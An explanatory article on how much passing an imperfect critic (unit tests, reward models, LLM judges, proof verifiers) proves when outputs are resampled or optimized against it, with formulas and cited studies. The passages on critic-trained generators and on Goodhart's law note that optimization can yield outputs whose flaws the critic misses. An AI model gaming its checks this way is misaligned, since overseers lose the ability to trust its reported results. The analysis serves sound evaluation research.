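# How much passing a fixed critic shows when outputs are optimized to pass it

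## What it means for an output to pass a critic

A generator produces candidate outputs, such as arguments, proofs, programs or answers to questions. A critic accepts, rejects or scores those outputs. It may be a suite of software tests, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which outputs people would prefer), a language model used as a judge, or a human reviewer. Developers pair generators with critics because language models write candidate answers faster than people can read them. In one prompt from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, the critic is a language model whose sole task is to find and report all issues in a proof, and it must not repair any of them.

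Iyengar (2026) points out in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that unit tests, majority votes, language-model judges and reward models all accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Passing such a critic therefore doesn't prove that an output is correct, which raises the question of how much confidence a pass justifies.

Often someone can run the program or look up the answer, so it hardly matters what passing a critic shows. Research mathematics is harder to check, because most open problems call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program could test, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The same paper describes a grading exercise in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. By comparison, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, written by an unreleased model to which it had posed roughly 4,000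 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The three withdrawals reflect only what people had found after one day, so three in 722 is not an error rate. Philosophical arguments are even harder to check, since no answer key exists and competent readers disagree about which conclusions are true.

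One project did grade the outputs that passed its critic. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent with a built-in natural-language verifier, on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. The verifier passed 212 responses. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that human mathematicians could firmly mark 200 of these as right or wrong. Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. A response that passed this critic therefore had about a one in three chance of being mathematically correct, and about a one in fifteen chance of also answering the intended question. Anyone assessing a critic has to decide first which of these counts as "correct".

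### The credibility formula

Three probabilities determine how likely a passing output is to be correct. The base rate, p, is the share of all the generator's outputs that are correct. The true pass rate, t, is the probability that a correct output passes, and the false pass rate, f, is the probability that a wrong output passes.

An output can pass in two ways. It can be correct and pass, which happens with probability p × t, or it can be wrong and pass, which happens with probability (1 − p) × f. The credibility of a passing output, meaning the probability that it is correct given that it passed, is the first of these as a share of both:

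credibility = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This expression is Bayes' theorem applied to a pass. Iyengar calls it the precision of acceptance, and *MatryoshkaThinking* (2025), a paper on recursive reasoning by language models, uses the same expression but writes p as "pass@1", the usual term for a model's accuracy on a single attempt.

Suppose that p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and that the generator writes 1,000 proofs. A hundred are correct, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are wrong, and 45 of those pass. The critic accepts 135 proofs, 90 of them correct, so credibility is 90/135, or about 0.67. A third of the accepted proofs are wrong, even though the critic stops 95% of wrong proofs, because the generator writes nine wrong proofs for every correct one. The 5% false pass rate is a share of the wrong outputs, though people tend to read it as a share of the accepted ones.

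The critic's contribution is easier to see in odds. Before the check, the odds that a proof is correct are 1 to 9. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that a pass multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, t/f, if the critic's errors are independent of the generator's given whether the proof is correct. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, so a pass raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67, as before.

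When t = f, the ratio is 1 and correct and wrong outputs pass equally often. A pass is then no evidence of correctness, and credibility stays at p however severe the critic looks. This is true of a critic that rejects 99% of outputs at random. When f exceeds t, a pass is evidence that the output is wrong. This can happen when a judge rewards confident prose but the correct proofs are hesitant and full of case distinctions. If t = 0.3 and f = 0.6, passing lowers an output's probability of being correct from 1/2 to 1/3. The reversal is hard to discover, but Aksu notes that anyone who knows about it can still use the critic by treating a rejection as evidence that the output is correct.

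### Credibility is not the same as evidence

The credibility of an output that passes depends on both the generator and the critic, while the likelihood ratio measures how much evidence the pass added. Three invented cases show that one can rise while the other falls.

| Case | p | t | f | Likelihood ratio | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked case | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.67 |
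| Same critic, far harder problems | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.02 |
| Strong generator whose rare errors nearly all pass | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

On the harder problems, a pass is exactly as strong evidence as before, but the output is still almost certainly wrong. With the strong generator, an output that passes is very probably right, but the check raises that probability only from 0.950 to 0.953. Someone who tracked only the share of accepted outputs that were correct would conclude that the check in this last system works very well, even though accepting every output would have done nearly as well.

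Similar drift happens with real critics. A fixed critic keeps the same standards and blind spots as the generator changes, but its false pass rate f still depends on the generator, because f is an average over the wrong outputs that generator produces. Iyengar measured f on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, using the original tests as the critic and a larger test suite to determine which programs were actually correct. Across 17 models, f rose almost in step with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. If correct programs always pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass fell from about 67 to about 3. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs fail on almost any input, while a strong model's wrong programs handle ordinary cases but fail on rare ones that a short test suite leaves out.

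The stronger model also has a higher base rate, so this doesn't make its accepted programs less trustworthy overall. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, stresses that for a given rate of critic error, the weaker the generator, the larger the share of its passing solutions that are wrong. Whether credibility rises or falls as a generator improves depends on whether the odds set by p or the ratio t/f changes faster.

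The drift varies by critic. Iyengar also tested 19 reward models on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, with a fixed score as the pass mark. For 16 of them, a larger generator's wrong answers passed more often than a smaller one's. The difference disappeared when he reset the pass mark separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. This correction can't be applied to a pass/fail test suite, which has no adjustable pass mark.

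Language-model judges can start with a low likelihood ratio. For eight judges on MATH-500, Iyengar found a true pass rate of 0.931 and a false pass rate of 0.507, which gives a ratio of about 1.8. A pass from such a judge raises the probability that an answer is correct from 50% to about 65%, or from 80% to about 88%. A reader who saw only the 88% might overrate the judge, because that answer was already likely to be correct.

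The human grading of Aletheia's responses measured credibility directly, at 31.5% for technical correctness, but it didn't measure the evidence in a pass, because the team graded only responses that had passed. The counts do put an upper limit on that evidence. If we exclude the 12 responses that the graders found ambiguous, and assume that the agent failed on all 488 problems for which the verifier passed nothing, the odds of a correct response rose from 63:625 before the check to 63:137 after it, a factor of about 4.6. This is the maximum because any correct responses among the 488 would lower the factor. Around 154 would lower it to 1, but that many would be unexpected on open problems, so the verifier was probably doing something useful.

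### Measuring selection pressure

The formula applies to a single output drawn at random and checked once. But before an output reaches a reader, someone has usually drawn many candidates and kept a good one, or trained the generator on the critic's verdicts. Selection pressure is the strength of this optimization, and researchers measure it in three ways.

The simplest measure of how strongly an output has been optimized to pass a critic is the number of attempts. Under best-of-n, the generator draws n candidates and the system keeps the one the critic scores highest, so the measure is n. When the critic's verdicts are used to train the generator, the natural measure is the number of training rounds. Unlike repeated sampling, training changes the generator, and each round starts from the version the previous round produced. The generator can therefore come to produce outputs whose flaws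 the critic misses, either deliberately or by habit.

The third measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which asks how far the selected outputs have moved from what the generator would have produced unaided. Let P(y) be the probability that the original generator produces output y, and Q(y) the probability that y is the output left after selection. Then

KL divergence = the sum over all y of Q(y) × log(Q(y)/P(y))

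The ratio Q(y)/P(y) is how many times as likely selection makes output y. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. In the worked case above, 13.5% of proofs pass. Discarding the rest makes each surviving proof 1/0.135, or 7.4, times as likely as before, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2.0, so the divergence is 2.0 nats. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the proofs are correct, so the divergence measures how far selection has shifted the distribution but not whether it has shifted toward correct proofs.

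For best-of-n there is a short formula:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by score and writing each one's position as a fraction u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, and the highest of n random outputs has density n × u^(n−1), so this density is also the ratio Q/P. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the highest of n outputs, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

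The KL divergence grows slowly with the number of candidates, n. It is 1.4 nats for ten candidates and 3.6 for a hundred. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), it rose from about 6 nats at n = 1,000 to about 10 at n = 60,000, so sixty times as many candidates added only about four nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice among its n draws. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most raise the better output's probability from one half to one, however large n is, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69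 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. It therefore works well for long proofs, which rarely repeat word for word, but not for yes-or-no answers.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator towards outputs that score well, needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a generator increase KL divergence without affecting the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. The paper concludes that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods.

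### Goodhart's law

The worry about selecting on an imperfect measure is older than these systems. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to fail once policymakers try to steer the economy by it. This is more precise than the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, because it describes a relationship that held while people only observed it and broke down when they started using it for control. With a critic, the relationship is that passing outputs tend to be correct. Someone confirms that it holds on ordinary outputs, then starts choosing outputs because they pass.

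Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways the link between a measure and a goal can fail. They say their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

- Regressional: choosing a high score also chooses for the error in the score.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds.
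- Causal: the person using the measure intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the link.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals breaks the link.

On their account, regressional failure can't be avoided with an inexact measure, though it can be mild. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add a rough order in which the failures appear as optimization grows stronger: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer this as a rule of thumb, not a measured result. If it is even roughly right, a critic tested only on lightly selected outputs may have shown only the first kind of failure.

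## Independent attempts filtered by accept or reject

The simplest way to get an output past a critic is to keep trying. The generator writes a candidate, the critic accepts or rejects it, and after each rejection the generator starts from scratch, until a candidate passes or the attempts run out. The generator doesn't change between attempts, and the critic judges each candidate once (judging the same candidate again raises separate problems).

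Iyengar derives the probability that this procedure ends with a correct output. Let a be the probability that a single attempt is correct and passes, and s the probability that a single attempt passes, whether or not it is correct:

a = pt

s = pt + (1 − p)f

The probability of ending with a correct output after at most N attempts is then

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The critic rejects each attempt with probability 1 − s. The procedure succeeds on attempt k if the critic rejects the first k − 1 candidates and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Summing this from k = 1 to N gives S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). The first factor, a/s, is the credibility formula. The second is the probability that at least one attempt passes, since the critic rejects all N with probability (1 − s)^N.

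In the worked example from the previous section, p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, so a = 0.09 and s = 0.135.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a correct output | Ends with a wrong output | Nothing passes | Credibility if something passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

Ten attempts succeed with probability 0.51, and more attempts can't raise that above 0.67. Extra attempts change the result only when no earlier attempt has passed, and two-thirds of the outputs that then pass are correct.

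For a single task with a known base rate, the number of independent attempts doesn't affect the credibility of an output that passes, so a proof found on the thousandth try is as credible as one found on the first. With more attempts, the chance that at least one wrong candidate would pass does rise, from 4.5% for one attempt to 37% for ten. But the chance that at least one correct candidate would pass also rises, from 9% to 61%, and any particular candidate that passes is still twice as likely to be correct as wrong.

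Iyengar's formula applies only if the attempts are independent. If the generator receives the critic's objections before trying again, its later attempts depend on its earlier ones, and both p and f may change from one attempt to the next.

A stricter critic requires more attempts. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, prove that sampling until an output passes takes 1/s attempts on average, which is 7.4 in the worked case. With only one attempt, filtering can't increase the number of correct outputs, because S_1 = pt, which is never more than p. Iyengar tested a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, with one attempt per bug. Submitting only the patches that a language-model critic scored above 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic rejected some good patches. The patches that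 passed could still have been more likely to be correct than unfiltered ones.

### Coverage and what the critic lets through

Researchers often report coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one of N attempts is correct. For a single task, this is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt is correct, and it approaches 1 as N grows if p is above zero. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. But someone still has to pick out the correct answer. They tried majority voting and reward models, and the best result from these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

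The same paper reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. A bug counted as fixed if a patch passed the project's unit tests. The tests were both the critic and the definition of correctness, so the false pass rate was zero by construction. The result shows that resampling finds patches that pass, but not how many of them a maintainer would accept.

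A critic's false passes have little effect on success when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that over N attempts they lower the probability of success by at most N × f, compared with a critic that has the same true pass rate but never accepts a wrong output. In the worked case, the probability of success after three attempts is 0.24 with false passes and 0.25 without them. After thirty attempts, it is 0.66 with them and 0.94 without. An evaluation with only a few attempts could therefore easily miss the ceiling on success.

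Coverage across a benchmark also grows far more slowly than the single-task formula suggests. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem on 27% of attempts. The problems' actual solve rates give 61% coverage after ten attempts, compared with 96% if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often follows a power law in the number of attempts, and Iyengar connects this to the spread of difficulty. On a single task, each attempt reduces the chance of having no correct answer by a constant factor, but when a benchmark has many nearly impossible tasks, some remain unsolved after very many attempts.

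### The number of attempts as evidence of difficulty

Unequal difficulty also changes how much a pass shows. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, and that nobody can tell which tasks are which. The critic has t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 on both kinds.

| Attempt that passes | Chance the task is solvable, given the earlier rejections | Base rate for this attempt | Credibility of the pass |
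|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

An output that passes on the first attempt is probably correct, but one that passes on the tenth is almost certainly wrong. The pass is equally strong evidence each time, with a likelihood ratio of 18 in every row. The difference comes from the earlier rejections. The critic rejects 52.5% of attempts at a solvable task and 95% of attempts at an impossible one, so each rejection cuts the odds that the task is solvable by nearly half. By the tenth attempt, nearly all the tasks still open are impossible, and any output that passes on an impossible task is wrong.

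The same arithmetic applies to a single task of unknown difficulty. A mathematician who runs a generator on one open problem doesn't know p, and a long run of rejections is a reason to think p is low. The earlier result, that the number of attempts doesn't affect credibility, therefore holds only for someone who already knows how hard the task is.

For 1,000 tasks of this mixed kind, the first five attempts produce about 455 correct and 138 wrong accepted outputs. The next five add 18 correct and 89 wrong. A reader who receives all the accepted outputs without attempt numbers should give each one a 0.77 probability of being correct after five attempts and 0.68 after ten. With unlimited attempts, this probability falls to 0.47, because every impossible task eventually yields an output that passes. It would therefore help if developers published the attempt number with each output.

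A late pass can also be a better sign than an early one. In the example, tasks differ in how hard they are to solve, but they can also differ in how often the critic accepts wrong outputs. Suppose that p = 0.1 and t = 0.9 on every task, and that f is 0.01 on half the tasks and 0.5 on the rest. A pass on the first attempt is then correct with probability 0.28, and a pass on the tenth with probability 0.90. Where the critic is lax, it usually accepts an output within a few attempts, so nearly all the tasks still open after nine rejections are ones where it is reliable. Interpreting the number of attempts therefore requires some idea of which kind of variation is larger.

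Changing the generator after a run of failures has limited benefit because different models tend to fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B each solve the same 38 of the 128 MATH problems less than 5% of the time. Splitting the attempts between the two models added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures were independent. Repeated rejection of one model's work is therefore partly evidence about the task itself.

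Iyengar also simulated a policy that stops work on a task once an output passes, since further attempts can't improve an output that is already accepted. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, this policy matched the success of a fixed plan while using 5–25% fewer resources. Using the saved resources on unresolved tasks raised success by about half a percentage point. The critic has rejected every earlier attempt at those tasks, so if the tasks differ mainly in difficulty, the extra passes will tend to be the least credible.

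The 700 Erdős problems that Feng and colleagues gave to Aletheia were probably also a mixture of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Of the 13 problems the team counts as addressed, eight already had solutions in the literature and five received solutions that seemed to be new, after the team reclassified another as an independent rediscovery. The team concluded that these problems had remained listed as open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Most of the 137 flawed responses that passed presumably came from problems the system could not solve.

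Those counts also suggest roughly what resampling would have done. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate how much evidence a pass provides, the verifier passed 137 of 625 wrong responses, a false pass rate of about 0.22. If each new attempt at an impossible problem passed with that probability, five attempts would produce at least one accepted but wrong proof 71% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because errors are much easier to miss on some problems than on others. Even so, if the team had rerun the system on each of the 488 problems with no accepted response until one passed, most of the new passes would probably have been flawed.

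### Resampling programs against unit tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by resampling until its programs passed. They used HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short programming tasks. As in Iyengar's later measurement, they used the original tests as the critic and the extended test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to judge whether a program was actually correct.

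They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models ranged from small ones like Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o, which was among the strongest at the time. They excluded tasks where a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so the critic in this experiment never rejected a correct program and t = 1. For each model, they compared accuracy on a single attempt with accuracy among programs that passed the original tests. The second number is the ceiling, which is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts.

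Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relationship was close to linear. For several models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. These models can't catch up by resampling, however cheap the attempts are, because even their accepted programs are wrong more often than GPT-4o's unchecked ones.

Much of the gap came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. One task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B, a small early model, also converted every number to an integer, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only integers.

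### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce false positives at a higher rate. But Iyengar, who used the programs they released, found that the false positive rate rises with the model's ability. The rank correlation between accuracy and false positive rate was 0.97 on HumanEval+ and 0.95 on MBPP+. Yet he describes his finding as a replication of theirs.

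The two findings are compatible because they concern different probabilities. In their main comparison, Stroebl and colleagues consider the share of passing programs that are wrong, P(wrong given pass), which is one minus credibility. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, P(pass given wrong), which is f. Suppose, for illustration, that Iyengar's weakest and strongest models, with f of 1.5% and 31%, have base rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and that t = 1. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are then wrong, against about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs pass the tests far more often, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more trustworthy.

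Iyengar's correlation therefore confirms that fixed tests pass stronger models' mistakes more often, but it doesn't retest the ceiling. His forecasts come closer. He fitted the success formula to a small number of attempts per task and predicted how often the submitted program would be correct with many more attempts. On HumanEval, with the original tests as critic, the predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for a fitted power law that has no ceiling built in. The difference is statistically significant but small. With a simulated critic whose error rates he controlled, the average error was 1.9 points for the formula and 7.6 for the power law.

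### When wrong answers have a cost

If a wrong output is no worse than no output, more attempts never hurt. Stroebl and colleagues studied the case where a wrong output is worse, such as when a program with a hidden bug goes into use. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty of 0 to 8 for a wrong program that passed, and gave 0 if nothing passed. They replayed up to 200 attempts per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders and averaged the results.

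With a penalty of 4 and computation treated as free, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The share of wrong programs among those that passed also rose with the number of attempts. They attribute this rise to the models finishing the easy tasks quickly, which left harder tasks where passes were more often wrong. So in their data, the variation in difficulty seems to have outweighed any variation in how lax the tests were.

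If accepting a wrong output does c times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, and q is the credibility of a pass on the next attempt, that attempt is worth making only if q exceeds c(1 − q), or equivalently, if q exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 0.5 when c = 1 and 0.8 when c = 4. In the example with half the tasks impossible, it is best to stop after four attempts when c = 1 and after one when c = 4. When c = 8, the threshold is 0.89, so even the first attempt isn't worth making, because a pass on it has a credibility of only 0.86.

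Stroebl and colleagues fitted a similar two-level model to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with a base rate of 0.87, and 42% as hard, with a base rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. In this model, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct with probability 0.84, on the second with 0.58 and on the third with 0.42. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts.

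These limits shouldn't be applied to other systems. The share of wrong passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those models when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The models date from 2024 or earlier, the tasks are short, and people wrote the tests. Current models will have different base rates and make different errors, which would have to be measured again. The formula for the ceiling doesn't depend on the models, tasks or tests used.

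### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the ceiling to measure how much a critic helps a particular generator. Their "verifier gain" is the credibility of passing outputs minus the base rate, which can be rewritten in terms of the critic's two error rates:

verifier gain = a/s − p = p(1 − p)(t − f)/s

The gain is zero when t = f and negative when wrong outputs pass more often than correct ones. It also shrinks when the generator is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The critic in the worked example adds 0.57 to the accuracy of a generator with p = 0.1 but only 0.02 when p = 0.001, although its likelihood ratio is 18 in both cases. Mukherjee and colleagues reach an equivalent expression by treating resampling as moving one probability distribution onto another.

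Lu and colleagues tested 37 language models as generators and critics on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku puzzles, school mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Their false positive rate is P(pass given wrong), the same as f here. To check whether the predicted gain matched real improvement, they ran resampling with all 144 generator-critic pairings of 12 of the models, allowing up to ten attempts. Pairs with a higher predicted gain improved more, and the match was closer at ten attempts than at three.

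Models were least useful as critics of their own work, somewhat more useful as critics of other models in the same family, and most useful as critics of models from other families. The more closely the generator's solutions resembled those the critic would have written, the more wrong solutions the critic accepted. Among models judging their own answers, those that were better at solving problems had higher false pass rates.

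One possible reason is that recent reasoning models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. An error that remains in the final answer may therefore be one the same model has already missed. This explanation is tentative because counting phrases is a crude measure of checking.

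Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, but a model that can't answer a factual question usually can't check an answer to it either.

Verifier gain can overstate what resampling will achieve when tasks differ in difficulty. Lu and colleagues calculate the share of accepted outputs that are correct over a whole dataset. In the example with half the tasks impossible, that share is 0.86 after one round of checking, which predicts a gain of 0.61 over the base rate of 0.25. Unlimited resampling would reach only 0.47, a gain of 0.22, because few of the outputs accepted in the first round come from impossible tasks, but every impossible task eventually has a wrong answer accepted. Their experiment wouldn't necessarily have revealed this, since predictions can correlate well with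 results even when all of them are too high. Calculating the ceiling for each task separately and then averaging avoids the problem, but it requires many labelled attempts per task.

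## Many arguments offered for one conclusion

People often pick a conclusion first and then look for arguments that support it, whereas the generator in the previous section was looking for a correct answer. A philosopher might ask a language model for a hundred arguments that governments should not discount the welfare of future people, have a critic judge each one, and publish one that passed. The reader sees only that one argument and that the critic accepted it, but how much it should persuade them depends on how many arguments the philosopher asked for.

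### How the evidence disappears

Let A be the probability that an argument passes if the conclusion is true, and B the probability that it passes if the conclusion is false. Assume for now that the critic's verdicts are independent once we fix whether the conclusion is true. If it is true, all n arguments fail with probability (1 − A)^n, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − A)^n. If it is false, the same reasoning gives 1 − (1 − B)^n. The likelihood ratio of "at least one passed" is therefore

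likelihood ratio = (1 − (1 − A)^n) / (1 − (1 − B)^n)

The worked case from the earlier sections gives values for A and B. Suppose 10% of the generator's arguments for a true conclusion are sound, meaning they reason validly from true premises. The critic passes 90% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones, so A = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. A false conclusion has no sound arguments, so B = 0.05.

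| Arguments written | At least one passes if the conclusion is true | At least one passes if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the conclusion, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.994 | 1.006 | 0.501 |

As n grows, (1 − A)^n and (1 − B)^n both shrink to zero, so the ratio tends to 1. With a hundred attempts, the philosopher will almost certainly have something to publish whether or not the conclusion is true, so the reader learns almost nothing from seeing it.

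A stricter critic delays this but doesn't prevent it. If the critic passes only 1% of unsound arguments, A is 0.099 and B is 0.01. The ratio is then 9.9 for one argument, 1.6 for a hundred and 1.007 for five hundred. Roughly speaking, a single passing argument is worthless as evidence once n is several times 1/B. The exception is a critic that never passes an argument for a false conclusion, as a correct program for checking formal proofs would not. B is then zero, and a single pass establishes the conclusion however many attempts came before it.

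### Why filtering answers is different

When the base rate is known, extra attempts don't make a passing answer less credible. Each answer is right or wrong separately, and the critic's verdicts help determine which one the reader sees, so if a different answer had been correct, the reader would probably have seen a different one. When every argument is for the same conclusion, the verdicts determine only which argument the reader sees.

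The soundness of the arguments is also correlated, because a false conclusion makes all of them unsound. The impossible tasks in the previous section were similar, since every attempt at one was wrong. Sharing a conclusion therefore also makes an argument that passes less likely to be sound. If the conclusion has a prior probability of 0.5, an argument that passes has a 0.49 probability of being sound if it was the only one written, but 0.33 if it was one of a hundred.

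The number of attempts matters to the extent that the reader relies on a critic that makes mistakes, and a person reading a long philosophical argument is usually such a critic. It doesn't matter to a reader who can verify the argument completely, because a sound argument establishes its conclusion even if 99 bad ones came before it.

### The same formula in medical research

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived the same ratio for several teams testing one hypothesis. The critic here is a test of statistical significance. It passes a real effect with probability 1 − β, called the power of the study, and passes a nonexistent effect with probability α, usually 0.05. If R is the odds that the effect is real before anyone studies it, and n teams run one study each, the probability that the effect is real given at least one significant result is

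PPV = R(1 − β^n) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n)

PPV stands for positive predictive value, the medical term for credibility. Expressed as odds, it is R × (1 − β^n)/(1 − (1 − α)^n), which is the formula above with A = 1 − β and B = α.

Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a significant result in one study raises the probability that a variant affects the risk twelvefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run the study and at least one gets a significant result, the formula gives a probability of about 2.5 in 10,000. (The paper prints 1.5, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Ioannidis concluded that the "hotter" a field is, the less likely its findings are to be true.

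In a response to Ioannidis, Goodman and Greenland (2007) called that claim erroneous. They argued that more studies produce more false positives in total but don't make any given study less trustworthy. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his table concerned the probability that at least one study is positive.

Their claims are compatible. A significant result from a study picked at random multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 12, however many other teams are working on it. Learning only that at least one of ten teams found a significant result multiplies the odds by 2.5. Readers in a competitive field often get the second kind of news, because teams that find nothing don't report it. Ioannidis added that having many teams leads to real progress when they share all their results. The arithmetic supports this, because if all ten teams published and exactly one had a significant result,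 the odds that the effect is real would fall by a factor of about 200.

Goodman and Greenland also objected that Ioannidis counted only whether each result was significant and ignored how strong it was. Strength also matters when a critic gives scores, because an argument that clears a much higher pass mark has a smaller B and so can remain informative after more attempts.

### Reporting every attempt

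If the arguer reports that k of the n arguments passed, the likelihood ratio becomes

likelihood ratio = (A/B)^k × ((1 − A)/(1 − B))^(n − k)

In the worked case, each pass multiplies the odds of the conclusion by 2.7 and each failure multiplies them by 0.91. About 13.5 in a hundred arguments should pass if the conclusion is true, and about five if it is false. Fourteen passes favour the conclusion by about 345 to 1, and five count against it by about 50 to 1. The evidence favours the conclusion if at least nine arguments pass. The same hundred arguments multiplied the odds by only 1.006 when the reader saw one survivor, but they can be very strong evidence in either direction when the reader sees how many passed.

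An arguer who stops at the first pass can get much of the same benefit by reporting the number of attempts. A pass on the first attempt is worth 2.7. If the first pass comes on the twelfth attempt or later, the attempts together count slightly against the conclusion, because the failures outweigh the pass.

These figures assume that the verdicts are independent, but a language model asked for a hundred arguments will probably repeat itself. Suppose it writes ten arguments, each in ten wordings, and the critic gives every wording of an argument the same verdict. If two of the ten arguments pass, the arguer can truthfully report 20 passes in 100. The formula for independent verdicts would count this as more than 200,000 to 1 in favour, but two passes in ten count as only 3.4 to 1. A useful report therefore includes the arguments, so that readers can see how many differ in more than wording.

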